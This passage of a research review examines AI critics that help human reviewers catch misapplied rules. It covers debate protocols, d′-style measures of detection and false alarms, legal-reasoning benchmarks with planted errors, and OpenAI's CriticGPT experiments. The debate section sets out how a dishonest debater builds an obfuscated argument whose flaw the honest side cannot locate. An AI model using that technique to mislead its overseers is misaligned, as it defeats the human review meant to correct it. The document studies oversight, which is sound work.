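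A critic can also find the weak point without recognizing how much it matters. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system for open mathematical problems, a critic accepted a proof that depended on an unsupported technical claim. A separate model, GPT-5.5 Pro, partly identified the weak point when given only the proof, but recommended only minor revisions. It agreed that the claim was unproved only after reading the human referees' reports. On another problem, the system's critic rejected the solution at every stage, although the referees judged the final version correct apart from minor revisions.

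### Arguments too long to fault

The narrowing in the prime-counting debate works only if Bob knows which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often keep the honest one from locating the error. They call the result an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so some step must be false, but neither can say which. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

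Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that a quick test shows is composite, though nobody is known to have factored it. The dishonest debater claims the number has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to know something about the factors to say which.

The recipe is to pick a subclaim that would probably be true if your answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong. You then argue that the subclaim supports your answer, and repeat. Eventually you either end up defending something true or have collected enough false but plausible claims to prove any answer you like. An honest argument can be just as long and depend on just as many steps. In both cases one side says the argument is sound and the other says it must contain a mistake somewhere, so the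 judge has no easy way to tell the two arguments apart.

This is a danger for long arguments. Barnes and Christiano still trust an argument that is short enough to check completely, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. Marla's case is short enough for a reviewer to check every condition and step. The danger would be greater if the decision about her intent rested on a small inference from each of several hundred emails, bills and statements.

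One possible solution is to require debaters to write out the complete argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols with this requirement in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opposing debater and studies proofs that a single model gives to a checker.

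Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep two models but change the second one's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, rather than having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she has named its direction correctly.

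Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither Alice nor Bob knows which. In the older kind of debate, Bob had to choose one, and he chose wrongly nine times out of ten. In the newer kind, he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points, and Alice gains little from a flaw that neither of them can find. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point.

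However, Bob can also defeat a correct argument by expressing a little doubt about many of its steps. To win, an honest Alice needs an argument that tolerates small doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of studies favour a drug, a quarter of the favourable ones would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4.

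They name legal arguments among those likely to have a small ρ. That is plausible for evidence of intent, where many weak indications point the same way, but less so for the rule itself. When a decision needs all of q conditions to hold, the failure of any one overturns it, and the probability that at least one fails can be as high as qε. So ρ equals q, and the protocol loses its advantage over picking a condition at random, because that advantage depends on ρ being much smaller than q. This hardly matters for a rule as short as Marla's.

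The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem, which came from the earlier definition of stability, and says that the protocol "mitigates" the problem. The theorem shows that a good enough Bob exists, but the procedure for constructing Bob needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. It is not known whether ordinary training would produce such a Bob. Bob outputs a set of probabilities, which may be useful for training Alice but don't give a human reviewer an objection to check.

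For a reviewer, the more practical reply to all three difficulties may be to have the critic identify the kind of problem it has found. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim plus a "witness", meaning whatever a verifier needs to check the claim. It counts a critique as valid only if the verifier upholds it within a fixed limit on effort. The critic can claim that the answer contains a specific error, that the question is ambiguous in a way that changes the answer, or that missing or unclear steps make the answer impossible to check within that limit. The second claim covers open texture, the third covers obfuscation, and requiring a witness discourages idle distinctions. In Marla's case, the witness would be the sentence about the lease and the condition it fails to defeat. But an easily impressed verifier will uphold bad critiques, so somebody has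 to measure what reviewers do with them.

### Telling help from suspicion

A critic can change people's verdicts without helping them to see anything. Something similar happens with models. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), the bare question "Are you sure?" led GPT-5.2 to abandon 20% of a sample of 20 correct answers. Criticism of its reasoning, with no hint that the answer was wrong, overturned none. Changing an answer is good when the answer was wrong and bad when it was right, which is why *ReCrit* (2026) treats the two kinds of change separately. The measures for human reviewers need the same separation:

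detection rate = misapplied decisions that the reviewer rejects ÷ all misapplied decisions

false alarm rate = sound decisions that the reviewer rejects ÷ all sound decisions

Either rate is easy to improve alone. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate, and one who accepts everything never raises a false alarm. Psychologists combine the two in a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

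d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The idea is that each decision gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, and the reviewer rejects the decision if that impression is above a cut-off. Misapplied decisions give a stronger impression on average than correctly applied ones, and d′ is the distance between the two averages. A more suspicious reviewer lowers the cut-off, which raises both rates but leaves d′ unchanged. d′ increases only if the reviewer gets better at telling the two kinds of decision apart.

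Take an invented set of 100 decisions, of which 20 misapply the rule and 80 are sound. The same reviewer works alone, then with critic A, then with critic B:

| Reviewer | Misapplied decisions caught (of 20) | Sound decisions rejected (of 80) | d′ | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 (40%) | 8 (10%) | 1.03 | 80 |
| With critic A | 14 (70%) | 24 (30%) | 1.05 | 70 |
| With critic B | 14 (70%) | 8 (10%) | 1.81 | 86 |

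Critic A triples the number of sound decisions the reviewer rejects and barely changes d′, though its maker could truthfully advertise that it raises the detection rate from 40% to 70%. A reviewer with the original d′ of 1.03 could catch the same 14 errors just by being more suspicious, and would reject about 25 sound decisions, roughly one more than with critic A. With critic B, the reviewer also catches 14 errors but rejects no more sound decisions than without a critic.

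Extra suspicion may still be worthwhile. Critic A prevents six misses but causes 16 wrongful rejections, so it helps overall if a miss does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. That might be true if a family wrongly refused a benefit can't pay its rent, while a wrongful rejection only sends the file back for a second look. But an office could get nearly the same result by telling its reviewers to be stricter.

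Overall accuracy hides most of this. The reviewer working alone gets 80 verdicts right, the same number as someone who approves every decision without reading it. So it helps to report accuracy separately for cases where the AI's decision was wrong and cases where it was right. The reviewer alone scores 40% on the wrong decisions and 90% on the right ones, compared with 70% and 70% with critic A, and 70% and 90% with critic B. A low score on the wrong decisions can be a sign of over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer or objection when it is wrong. Experiments on AI assistance use this split to look for over-reliance. When a critic is involved, its objections can be split the same way, by measuring how often the reviewer follows sound objections and how often the reviewer follows mistaken ones.

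Critics need to be scored separately on right and wrong answers. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) does this for a mathematical model's verdicts. An early version of the model judged only 4% of answers to be wrong when 29% were. Its overall accuracy would look respectable because most of the answers it approved were right, but it would be of little use for finding mistakes.

These comparisons are unreliable in small experiments. With 20 misapplied decisions, each d′ in the table has a standard error of about 0.35. If the results for the lone reviewer and critic B had come from separate groups, even the gap between 1.03 and 1.81 would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. The measures also need an answer key, which exists only for cases where the rule settles the answer. For open questions, researchers can first ask several experts and set aside the cases on which they disagree.

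### How often to believe a flag

The reviewer also needs to know how likely a given objection is to be right, which depends on how common errors are as well as on how good the critic is. Suppose 10% of steps are bad, and a critic flags 88% of bad steps and clears 90% of good ones. Out of 1,000 steps, it flags 88 of the 100 bad ones and 90 of the 900 good ones. About half of its 178 flags are therefore right, even though its d′ is high, at 2.46.

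This critic's flags would be right 79% of the time if 30% of the steps were bad, but only 8% of the time if 1% were. A test set in which researchers have deliberately put errors in half of the answers will therefore make a critic's flags look far more trustworthy than they would be in an office where most decisions are sound. If the critic's mistakes are independent, as in the calculation for LegalReasoner's verifier, it would also flag at least one step in 41% of completely sound five-step decisions.

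*ACT as Human* (2025) had models look for errors in machine-made labels, and their false alarms came to roughly 5% to 15% of each dataset. On a collection of about 50,000 images, GPT-4o raised 2,805 false alarms when it checked its own labels, compared with 4,866 for random picking. A person can dismiss a wrong flag on a picture of a cat at a glance, but dismissing one about Marla's lease means going back to the rule and the facts. A reviewer who has done that several times for nothing may stop reading the flags closely.

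## Tests without human reviewers: how often models misapply rules and whether other models notice

How much a reviewer can trust a critic's flags depends partly on how common errors are. Three studies have counted misapplied rules in models' answers and reported rates from 3.5% to almost 90%. The range is this wide mostly because the researchers counted different things.

### Counting misapplied rules

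The civil procedure questions that include Marla's give the cleanest count of misapplied rules, because the prompt already contains the law. Mishra and colleagues gave four students the expert's answers and had them annotate 120 chains of reasoning that four models had produced on the same 30 questions. As a check, three of the students annotated the same ten chains separately. They agreed closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

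Of the 537 steps, 132 contained an error, or about one in four. The annotators labelled 115 of these as misinterpretations. That category includes misunderstanding a rule as well as misapplying it to the facts, so 115 is roughly an upper limit on the number of application errors. The models were given the text of the law, and only eight steps contained a "factual hallucination", meaning an invented or misreported fact. Another eight were irrelevant to the question.

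These errors usually led to a wrong answer. About 70 of the 120 chains ended in a wrong answer, and in 59 of those the annotators blamed a faulty step. In the other 11, the steps were sound but didn't support the conclusion. Only nine chains reached the right answer through a faulty step.

In *RuleWeaver*, models have to find the rules as well as apply them. Each of its 96 scenarios needs five rules from a pool of 200. The benchmark measures rule recall, the share of the needed rules that an answer cites, and rule precision, the share of cited rules that it applies correctly. GPT-5.5 scored 69% on recall and 75% on precision when the five rules came from the same kind of source, such as contracts. When they came from four different kinds, the eleven models' average recall fell by about 12 points, while average precision rose slightly. So rules can get much harder to find without getting harder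 to apply.

About 290 answers cited all five of the rules they needed, but 66% of these still misapplied at least one cited rule, compared with 55% of all answers. An answer that cites more rules has more chances to misapply one, so the higher figure doesn't show that models apply rules less accurately when they find the right ones. Precision is also a slightly imperfect measure of misapplication, because citing an irrelevant rule presumably lowers it too.

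A side test avoids that problem by showing the models only the five rules they needed. MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest of the eleven at applying rules, cited 85% of those rules but applied only 56% of the ones it cited correctly. Because it had no wrong rules to choose from, nearly all of the remaining 44% must have been misapplied.

These scores probably understate what the models can do, because the researchers switched off extended reasoning wherever they could. The rules are also more complicated than most statutes, because each began as a simple if-then statement and went through five rounds of added conditions, negations, exceptions and conflicts.

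Chen, Zhang and colleagues seem to report something quite different. They gave one label to each of the 430 exam answers that their LEGO system got wrong. Only 15 answers (3.5%) were labeled "fact subsumption", which means matching facts to the wrong elements of a rule. The most common label, given to 158 answers, was for choosing the wrong provision.

Much of the difference comes from how errors are labeled. Another 89 answers skipped a prerequisite, for example by awarding damages for breach before checking that there was a valid contract, and 30 more ignored an exception. Both are application errors as this report uses the term, and including them raises the total to 134 answers, or 31%.

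The coding rule further lowers the share of errors counted as misapplication. Chen, Zhang and colleagues labelled each answer by the earliest step that made it unrecoverable. LEGO has to retrieve its own provisions, so if it retrieves a wrong one, the label records that mistake and not any misapplication that follows. In Mishra and colleagues' study, the models already had the law, and annotators labelled every step.

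| Study | Source of the rules | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | In the prompt | Faulty steps | 87% misinterpretations |
| *RuleWeaver* | A pool of 200 rules | All answers | 55% misapply a cited rule |
| *RuleWeaver* | A pool of 200 rules | Answers citing all five needed rules | 66% misapply a cited rule |
| LEGO | Retrieved from the Civil Code | Wrong answers, by first fatal step | 3.5% fact subsumption, 31% with skipped prerequisites and exceptions |

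There is also reason to doubt that wrong provisions caused all 158 failures. With the provisions it retrieved itself, LEGO got 40.5% of the questions right, only five questions fewer than when it had the provisions from the official explanations. If the wrong provision had been the only problem in those 158 answers, supplying the right ones should have corrected far more than five. Five is a net figure, so some answers may have got worse while others improved. Even with the right provision, the model probably still misapplied or ignored it in many of those cases.

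### Mistakes that models share

A critic is less likely to notice a misapplied rule if it would have made the same mistake. Chen, Zhang and colleagues print several questions that LEGO answered correctly and all 13 comparison systems got wrong. In one, a man's leaking house keeps flooding the corridor his neighbour uses. He refuses to fix the leak and mocks her in public, and she develops anxiety. The systems had to identify which remedies she can claim.

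Eleven of the 13 systems, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, accepted every remedy on the list. One of these was a public apology for "obvious mental pressure". The Civil Code requires *serious* mental harm for that remedy, and according to the official answer the facts fall short. The systems had stretched a vague term. (The neighbour has a medical record of her symptoms, so the official answer isn't beyond argument.)

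Chen, Zhang and colleagues chose these questions to show where LEGO does well, so the questions don't measure how often models fail together. A model might also spot a mistake in another model's answer that it would have made itself. But asking a second model is less of a safeguard when 11 of 13 systems make the same mistake.

### A checker that had the answer key

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether a model could find the errors their annotators had found. Their checker made several calls to GPT-4o. One looked for any error, others looked for particular types, and the last merged the results into one explanation for each step. An early version, which only had to name the type of error, often confused misinterpretations with irrelevant or invented material. In the final version, an error counted as found only if the checker's explanation matched the annotators'.

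On the 537 hand-coded steps, the results were:

| | Annotators found an error | Annotators found no error |
|---|---|---|
| Checker flagged the step | 115 | 44 |
| Checker cleared the step | 17 | 361 |

The checker caught 87% of the faulty steps and wrongly flagged 11% of the sound ones, for a d′ of about 2.4. About 72% of the steps it flagged were faulty. Depending on which model had written the chain, it caught 84% to 91% of the faulty steps and cleared 86% to 94% of the sound ones.

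The checker had the expert's explanation in its prompt and only had to spot where a chain departed from it. The figures would be excellent for a critic working without that help, but they are better read as an upper estimate of what GPT-4o could have done alone. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might do as well unaided, but this experiment didn't test that.

Even the answer key was not enough for every model. Mishra and colleagues gave the same prompts to Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested it on the chains written by Mistral-7B. It caught 78% of the faulty steps but cleared only 21% of the sound ones, flagging about 32 of the 41 faulty steps and 75 of the 94 sound steps. About 30% of the steps it flagged were faulty, roughly the same share as among all the steps, so its flags were no more informative than picking steps at random, which the detection rate alone does not show.

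GPT-4o's results for whole chains are more encouraging. It wrongly flagged 8 of the 36 chains in which every step was sound, or 22%. If its false alarms had fallen independently on the steps, it would have flagged roughly 40%, so they must have clustered in certain chains.

The checker's false alarms still distort the results when it replaces human annotators. Mishra and colleagues ran it on 875 reasoning chains from five models, covering all 175 questions. GPT-4o answered 74% of the questions correctly, but by the checker's count only 45% of its chains were both correct and free of faulty steps. The gap between these two measures averaged 27 points across the five models, which Mishra and colleagues take as a sign that models often reach right answers through superficial patterns.

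In the hand-coded sample, though, the same kind of gap averages only about 12 points. For the four models in that sample, the checker's figure on the full set is still about 27 points. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ, but it suggests that much of the apparent bad reasoning behind right answers is sound reasoning that the checker wrongly flagged.

The checker also can't distinguish a right answer with a complete argument from a right answer whose argument omits a step. Mishra and colleagues consider this a minor problem, since their annotators found only one such case. Wrong answers with missing steps were more common. The checker had the answer key, so when an answer was wrong but no step was faulty, it could work out that something was missing. Without the key, it would have found only sound steps leading to a plausible conclusion. This fits the argument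 that models are better at judging the text they are given than at listing what it leaves out.

Mishra and colleagues tested one simple use of their findings by describing the common error types in the prompt before the model answered. With Llama-3-8B, this improved accuracy under all four prompting methods they tried, but by at most 4 percentage points, or seven of 175 questions. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it helped under two methods and hurt under the other two, including one that asks the model to correct itself. They attribute the losses to self-doubt. The small gains are weak evidence against critics, because a general warning about misinterpretation is very different from an objection that names the faulty step.

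### Errors planted in court judgments

Labeling errors by hand is slow, so researchers often plant them instead. *AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments, some left as the court wrote them and others altered to contain an error. A model first has to decide whether a judgment contains an error, then identify whether the error concerns the charge, the prison term or the fine, and finally correct it.

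Li and colleagues planted six types of error. Only some are application errors:

| Seeded error | Printed example | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong charge | A man takes a deposit for land he has no right to sell. Contract fraud becomes ordinary fraud. | Mostly a citation error, as the judgment now cites the article on another offence |
| Missing charge | A drunk driver causes a crash and turns violent at the blood test. Only the driving offence remains. | A missing rule |
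| Prison term outside the legal limits | A woman issues false invoices. One year becomes six years and two months. | Application error |
| Ignored sentencing factor | A man who helped launder money turns himself in. Six months becomes four years and seven months. | Mixed: the surrender stays in the facts, but the rule on surrender disappears |
| Fixed fine outside the limits | A man sells fake invoices. A fine of 50,000 yuan becomes 9,077. | Application error |
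| Proportional fine outside the limits | A bank employee gains 80,000 yuan from illegal lending. A fine of 160,000 yuan becomes 432,171. | Application error |

The wrong charge is a borderline application error, because a judge usually picks the wrong offence after misjudging the facts. The three clear application errors all involve numbers. A model finds them by working out which range applies and checking whether the figure falls inside it. Nothing in the benchmark is much like deciding whether Marla's plans are open-ended.

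GPT-5.1 gave the right verdict on 86% of the judgments and Qwen3-Max on 92%. Li and colleagues report accuracy alongside averages over the sound and the altered judgments, and these figures are consistent only if one group is about four times as large as the other. A program that gave the same verdict every time could therefore score about 80%, which makes the two models' scores less impressive than they look. LawLLM-7B, a model specialised in law, scored 26%, which means it put nearly every judgment in the smaller group.

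The same arithmetic gives d′, a fairer measure. Qwen3-Max was right on about 94% of the larger group and 86% of the smaller one, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. GPT-5.1 was right on about 87% and 84%, which gives about 2.1. These values are the same whichever group contains the errors. So both models could tell sound judgments from altered ones without an answer key. Both date from autumn 2025, and newer models presumably do better.

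The models were worst at detecting errors in fines, especially proportional ones. To check a proportional fine, a model has to find the right amount in the story, choose the right multiple and do the arithmetic, and a mistake at any step makes an unlawful fine look lawful. The result is still a little surprising, because miscounted thresholds should be among the easier application errors for a critic to catch.

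Correcting errors was much harder than detecting them. The models had to correct a charge, term or fine that the prompt identified as wrong. GPT-5.1 succeeded 51% of the time and Qwen3-Max 74%. The models were good at replacing a wrong charge but poor at supplying a missing one, another sign that they have trouble with omissions.

Part of the gap between detection and correction comes from how the benchmark scores corrections. It compares the model's figure with the sentence the court chose, but a court can usually choose among many lawful sentences, so a model could propose a lawful term and still be marked wrong. The gap still matters for critics, because a model that can't work out the legal limit can't write an objection specific enough to check quickly.

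### What the checker needs to see

Li and colleagues also varied what Qwen3-Max could read before it gave its verdict:

| Material supplied | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Facts and judgment | 91.8% |
| Facts, judgment and the court's original reasoning | 97.1% |
| The same, with the text of the relevant articles | 95.8% |
| Facts, judgment and the altered reasoning | 94.6% |
| The same, with the text of the articles it cites | 92.8% |

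Adding the text of the law lowered the score slightly in both cases. Li and colleagues suggest that the long articles add noise, and the articles are several times longer than the judgments. Qwen3-Max may also have already known the Chinese criminal code well enough. In the last row, the articles come from the altered judgment and may be the wrong ones. The differences are too small for firm conclusions, at only one or two points, and judging by the scores for naming the type of error, this comparison used only one type. But the result is what one would expect if the difficulty lies in applying the rule to the facts, because rereading the rule doesn't help with that.

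Although the table deserves little weight, it also shows that reasoning helped Qwen3-Max even when the reasoning had been altered. Perhaps a written argument gives the checker something to compare with the facts, which makes contradictions easier to see. That would support asking for reasons before a critic reviews a decision. But the altered reasoning may have helped only because the alterations left traces in the text.

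### What planted errors cannot show

Several of the printed examples contain such traces. The courts in these examples fined people 5,000, 50,000 or 160,000 yuan, while the altered fines are 9,077 and 432,171 yuan. A model could learn to flag any fine that isn't a round number without learning what the law allows. When Li and colleagues removed a mitigating factor, they cut the phrase that described it, which leaves a broken sentence in the English versions. In the drunk-driving example, they took the reasoning and penalty from a similar case, so the altered judgment revokes a probation that doesn't appear in the facts.

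Nobody has measured how much of the detection score is due to these traces. A model's own misapplications, such as the step about Marla's lease, don't have them.

Planted errors are also limited to those their makers think of. Li and colleagues consulted a prosecutor about common errors, so their error types are realistic, but they needed errors that were certainly wrong and that they could produce by the thousand. A sentence above the legal maximum meets both requirements. Reviewers are more likely to need help with a doubtful finding of intent, which meets neither.

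The benchmark treats the unaltered judgments as sound because a court issued them, so it counts any objection to them as a false alarm. But the original judgment in the wrong-charge example convicts the man of contract fraud under Article 244 of China's Criminal Law, which concerns forced labour. Contract fraud is in Article 224. This may only be a typing error, but a critic would lose a point for correctly pointing it out.

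Li and colleagues' comparison with people has a different gap, because it apparently included no unaltered judgments. On a subset of 150 judgments, human annotators had a macro-F1 of 49.5 for detection and Qwen3-Max had 48.5. Macro-F1 averages the scores for the two classes, so if one class is missing, it scores zero and the maximum is 50. The annotators then classified every error correctly, so their score near 50 makes sense only if the subset contained only altered judgments. On that reading, the annotators caught about 147 of the 150 errors and the model about 141.

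Li and colleagues' conclusion that people substantially outperform the models holds for correction, where the annotators scored 70 and Qwen3-Max scored 54, but the difference in detection is only about six judgments. The subset also contains no sound judgments, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

### A model grader against real examiners

Having experts mark real work avoids the artificiality of planted errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The exam has a multiple-choice test of legal knowledge and a written part, in which candidates get two hours to analyse a case. The models took it under the same conditions as the human candidates.

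The models did well enough on the knowledge test, but none passed the written part. Karp and colleagues found that a model grader's assessments often diverged from the official committee's. They list invented material, wrongly cited provisions and weak argument among the models' faults. An overall mark combines all of these, so the study doesn't show whether the grader overlooked application errors in particular. Wrong citations alone might explain some of the failures.

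*RuleWeaver* also relies on a model grader, whose record looks much better. The grader's total scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 to 0.84 with human scores, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 between pairs of human graders. A correlation of about 0.8 is good enough to rank models on an average of 96 scenarios, but it leaves plenty of room for error on any single answer, and a reviewer deciding one family's benefit claim needs that answer to be right. Karp and colleagues make a similar point about law, where being correct on average is not the aim.

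### Mistaking a rule's wording for its application

*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer picture of one way that models go wrong. The task was to decide whether a passage from a French court decision applies a given article of the Civil Code without citing it by number. It didn't cover whether the court applied the article correctly, but a critic has to recognise an application before it can judge one.

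The researchers used OpenAI's o3 to pick out likely passages and told it to answer no when in doubt. Legal experts then examined 1,015 of the pairs it had accepted and rejected 565 of them. One of the researchers had chosen these pairs to cover many different articles, so the proportion is not o3's general error rate. The experts also examined 100 pairs that o3 had rejected and agreed with it on all of them. When o3 was wrong, it had almost always seen an application where there was none.

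Floro and colleagues then used the experts' verdicts to train a classifier that combined four language models. It was right on 77% of the pairs, but in 66 cases it wrongly reported that the court was applying the article. In 37 of those, the passage contained the article's language but the court wasn't applying the article. In one, a commercial lease had copied the Civil Code's list of major repairs almost word for word. Both experts saw that the court was interpreting the lease, but the classifier gave an 80% probability that the court was applying the Code. In another, the language came from a party's argument that the court was only reporting.

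The same weakness would be serious in a critic, because a critic that looks for the rule's words would pass an answer that states the rule without applying it. The classifier is much weaker than current frontier models, so its rate of such mistakes won't carry over to them, but o3's errors suggest that stronger models have had a similar tendency.

The study's title refers to a further finding, a link between human and machine difficulty. The two main experts disagreed on a third of the pairs, and a third expert settled those. Among pairs judged to contain no application, the classifier raised false alarms on 14.3% of the disputed ones and 8.4% of the undisputed ones, a real but modest difference. Disputed pairs account for two thirds of all false alarms (45 of 66), partly because the third expert found no application in 93% of the disputed pairs. They therefore make up more than half of the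 pairs on which a false alarm was possible.

The classifier's confidence was more misleading. Of the pairs it gave an 80% to 90% probability of being applications, 98% of the undisputed ones were applications, but only 38% of the disputed ones were. The second figure is rough because it comes from just 24 pairs, but a reviewer who relied on the classifier's confidence would have had no warning that lawyers disagreed about the case.

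## Human reviewers working with a critic: the CriticGPT experiments

None of those tests had a person judge an answer after reading a critique. OpenAI ran the best-known experiments that did, on summaries in 2022 and on computer code in 2024, when it introduced CriticGPT. CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 and long out of date, but its training method could still be adapted to rule application. OpenAI also recorded in some detail what people did with its objections.

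### Summaries with hidden flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, paid labellers read a summary of one aspect of a longer text and listed everything wrong with it. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques written by a model and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries came from the model, from people trying to write good ones, and from people who deliberately hid a flaw and wrote down what it was.

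Labellers who saw the model's critiques listed about 50% more faults than those who didn't. They could have been better at detecting faults or just more suspicious. Assisted labellers criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for unassisted labellers, and reworded only 15% of the critiques they adopted. Labellers who accepted whatever critiques the model offered would produce similar figures.

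The researchers saw this problem, so they asked the people who had hidden the flaws to check the lists. Assisted labellers had found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those working alone. The checkers considered 71% of the assisted group's objections valid and 73% of the other group's. The critiques therefore helped people find flaws they would have missed, but they also led to more invalid objections because the lists were longer. Valid objections rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Since every summary in this check contained a flaw, the researchers couldn't measure how often a critique would persuade a reviewer that a sound summary was flawed.

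The task was also easy. OpenAI acknowledged in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) that people are good at judging summaries and need only about ten minutes for each. Most of the model's critiques pointed out missing material, an ability that could also help with finding skipped conditions. Missed exceptions may be harder to find, though, because they may be in a statute that nobody has opened, while everything a summary omits is in the source text.

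### Training a critic on planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* moved to a harder job, reviewing Python programs written by ChatGPT. Training a critic for this is awkward because nobody has a full list of the bugs in an ordinary program. A contractor who compares two critiques may not know whether an obscure objection is true, and can't penalise a critic for missing a bug that the contractor also missed. OpenAI's solution was to plant the bugs:

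1. A contractor edits a program by ChatGPT so that it contains a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if a colleague had written it. In one example, a function should return several separate lists but returns the same list several times, so a change to one changes them all.
2. The contractor checks the bug against an existing critic, which must miss it in at least one of three attempts. If the critic finds it every time, the contractor makes it subtler.
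3. The same contractor ranks four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description. The contractor also scores each one for whether it catches the planted bug, misses other serious problems, includes a nitpick or reports a hallucinated problem.
4. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the contractors' overall rankings.
5. The critic then practises writing critiques, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds that the reward model scores highly more likely.

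OpenAI didn't strictly enforce the one-in-three rule, but its researchers found that the rule made the bugs noticeably harder to spot. Critics trained without any planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

The last step rewards critiques that are predicted to win approval, whether or not they are true. Contractors know whether a critique has caught the bug they planted, but they can't be as sure about its other claims, so a plausible but false claim can still earn a good ranking. Before OpenAI added a search step, CriticGPT had also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A critic for benefit decisions that was trained mostly on altered amounts and dates might similarly stop commenting on intent.

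One side experiment supports asking a critic for objections and not just a verdict. The researchers trained other models only to say whether someone had tampered with a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

### Choosing how much to object

Longer critiques contain more inventions, but they are also more likely to include the real bug. OpenAI controlled this trade-off with a search at the moment of writing. Each of CriticGPT's comments is attached to a highlighted piece of the program. The search makes the critic begin a highlight, samples four ways of continuing and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes the critic add another highlight to each of those, and so on for four rounds. That produces 28 candidate critiques, and the search picks the one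 with the highest score:

search score = reward + length modifier × number of highlights

Suppose three candidates remain. The numbers are invented:

| Candidate | Reward | Highlights | Score, modifier 0 | Score, modifier 0.2 | Score, modifier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2.0 | 1 | **2.0** | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Medium | 1.7 | 3 | 1.7 | **2.3** | 3.2 |
| Long | 0.8 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | **3.3** |

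The length modifier sets how much reward the search can lose for each extra highlight. Going from the short critique to the medium one lowers the reward by 0.15 per extra highlight, so the search selects the medium one over the short one if the modifier is above 0.15. Going from the medium critique to the long one lowers the reward by 0.45 per extra highlight, presumably because the reward model predicts that contractors will dislike some of the long critique's comments. The search selects the long one only if the modifier is above 0.45.

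OpenAI tried four settings, which averaged two to five highlights, and used four highlights by default. Changing the modifier trades missed errors for false ones, much as moving a suspicious reviewer's cut-off does. The researchers say they don't know which setting would help people most, because finding out would mean repeating the whole exercise at each setting.

### What the reviewers gained

The reviewers in the main experiment were contractors with a median of five years' self-reported Python experience. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took about 50 minutes per program. In the assisted condition, the form came pre-filled with CriticGPT's critique. Reviewers often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own.

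Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. Assisted reviewers wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than reviewers working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, so most of the coverage came from the critic. The assisted reviewers mainly removed some of its mistakes. Their critiques had fewer hallucinated problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, though more than those of unassisted reviewers.

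On bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally, raters preferred critiques written with CriticGPT's help to unassisted ones 60.4% of the time. They preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques to the unassisted ones 62.8% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, but it's striking that about an hour of an experienced programmer's attention did not make the critiques more popular. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) presents the 60.4% result as a claim that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". That figure measures how often raters preferred one written critique to another, so 50% would mean no difference. It doesn't show that reviewers reached more correct verdicts.

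The main experiment didn't ask for verdicts. Every program in the two test sets had a known bug, so there were no sound programs for a reviewer to reject, which makes it impossible to calculate d′.

The researchers attribute the weak unassisted reviews first to how short they were, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular programming libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs. If people missed errors mostly because they stopped looking too soon, a checklist of conditions might recover some of the benefit without any AI.

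In a smaller experiment, described in an appendix, people did have to reach a verdict. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, each with a model's critique. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. The critiques made no significant difference, and the researchers call the results "broadly negative".

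The researchers suspect the test was unfair to the critic. They had generated many solutions to find wrong ones that would fool people, but the critic, an early version without the search, got only one attempt at each. A better critic might well have helped. Still, a reviewer of a legal decision is in much the same position as these contractors, because both must reach a verdict without being able to run anything to check it. This result therefore deserves more weight than its place in an appendix suggests.

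### A second look at "flawless" answers

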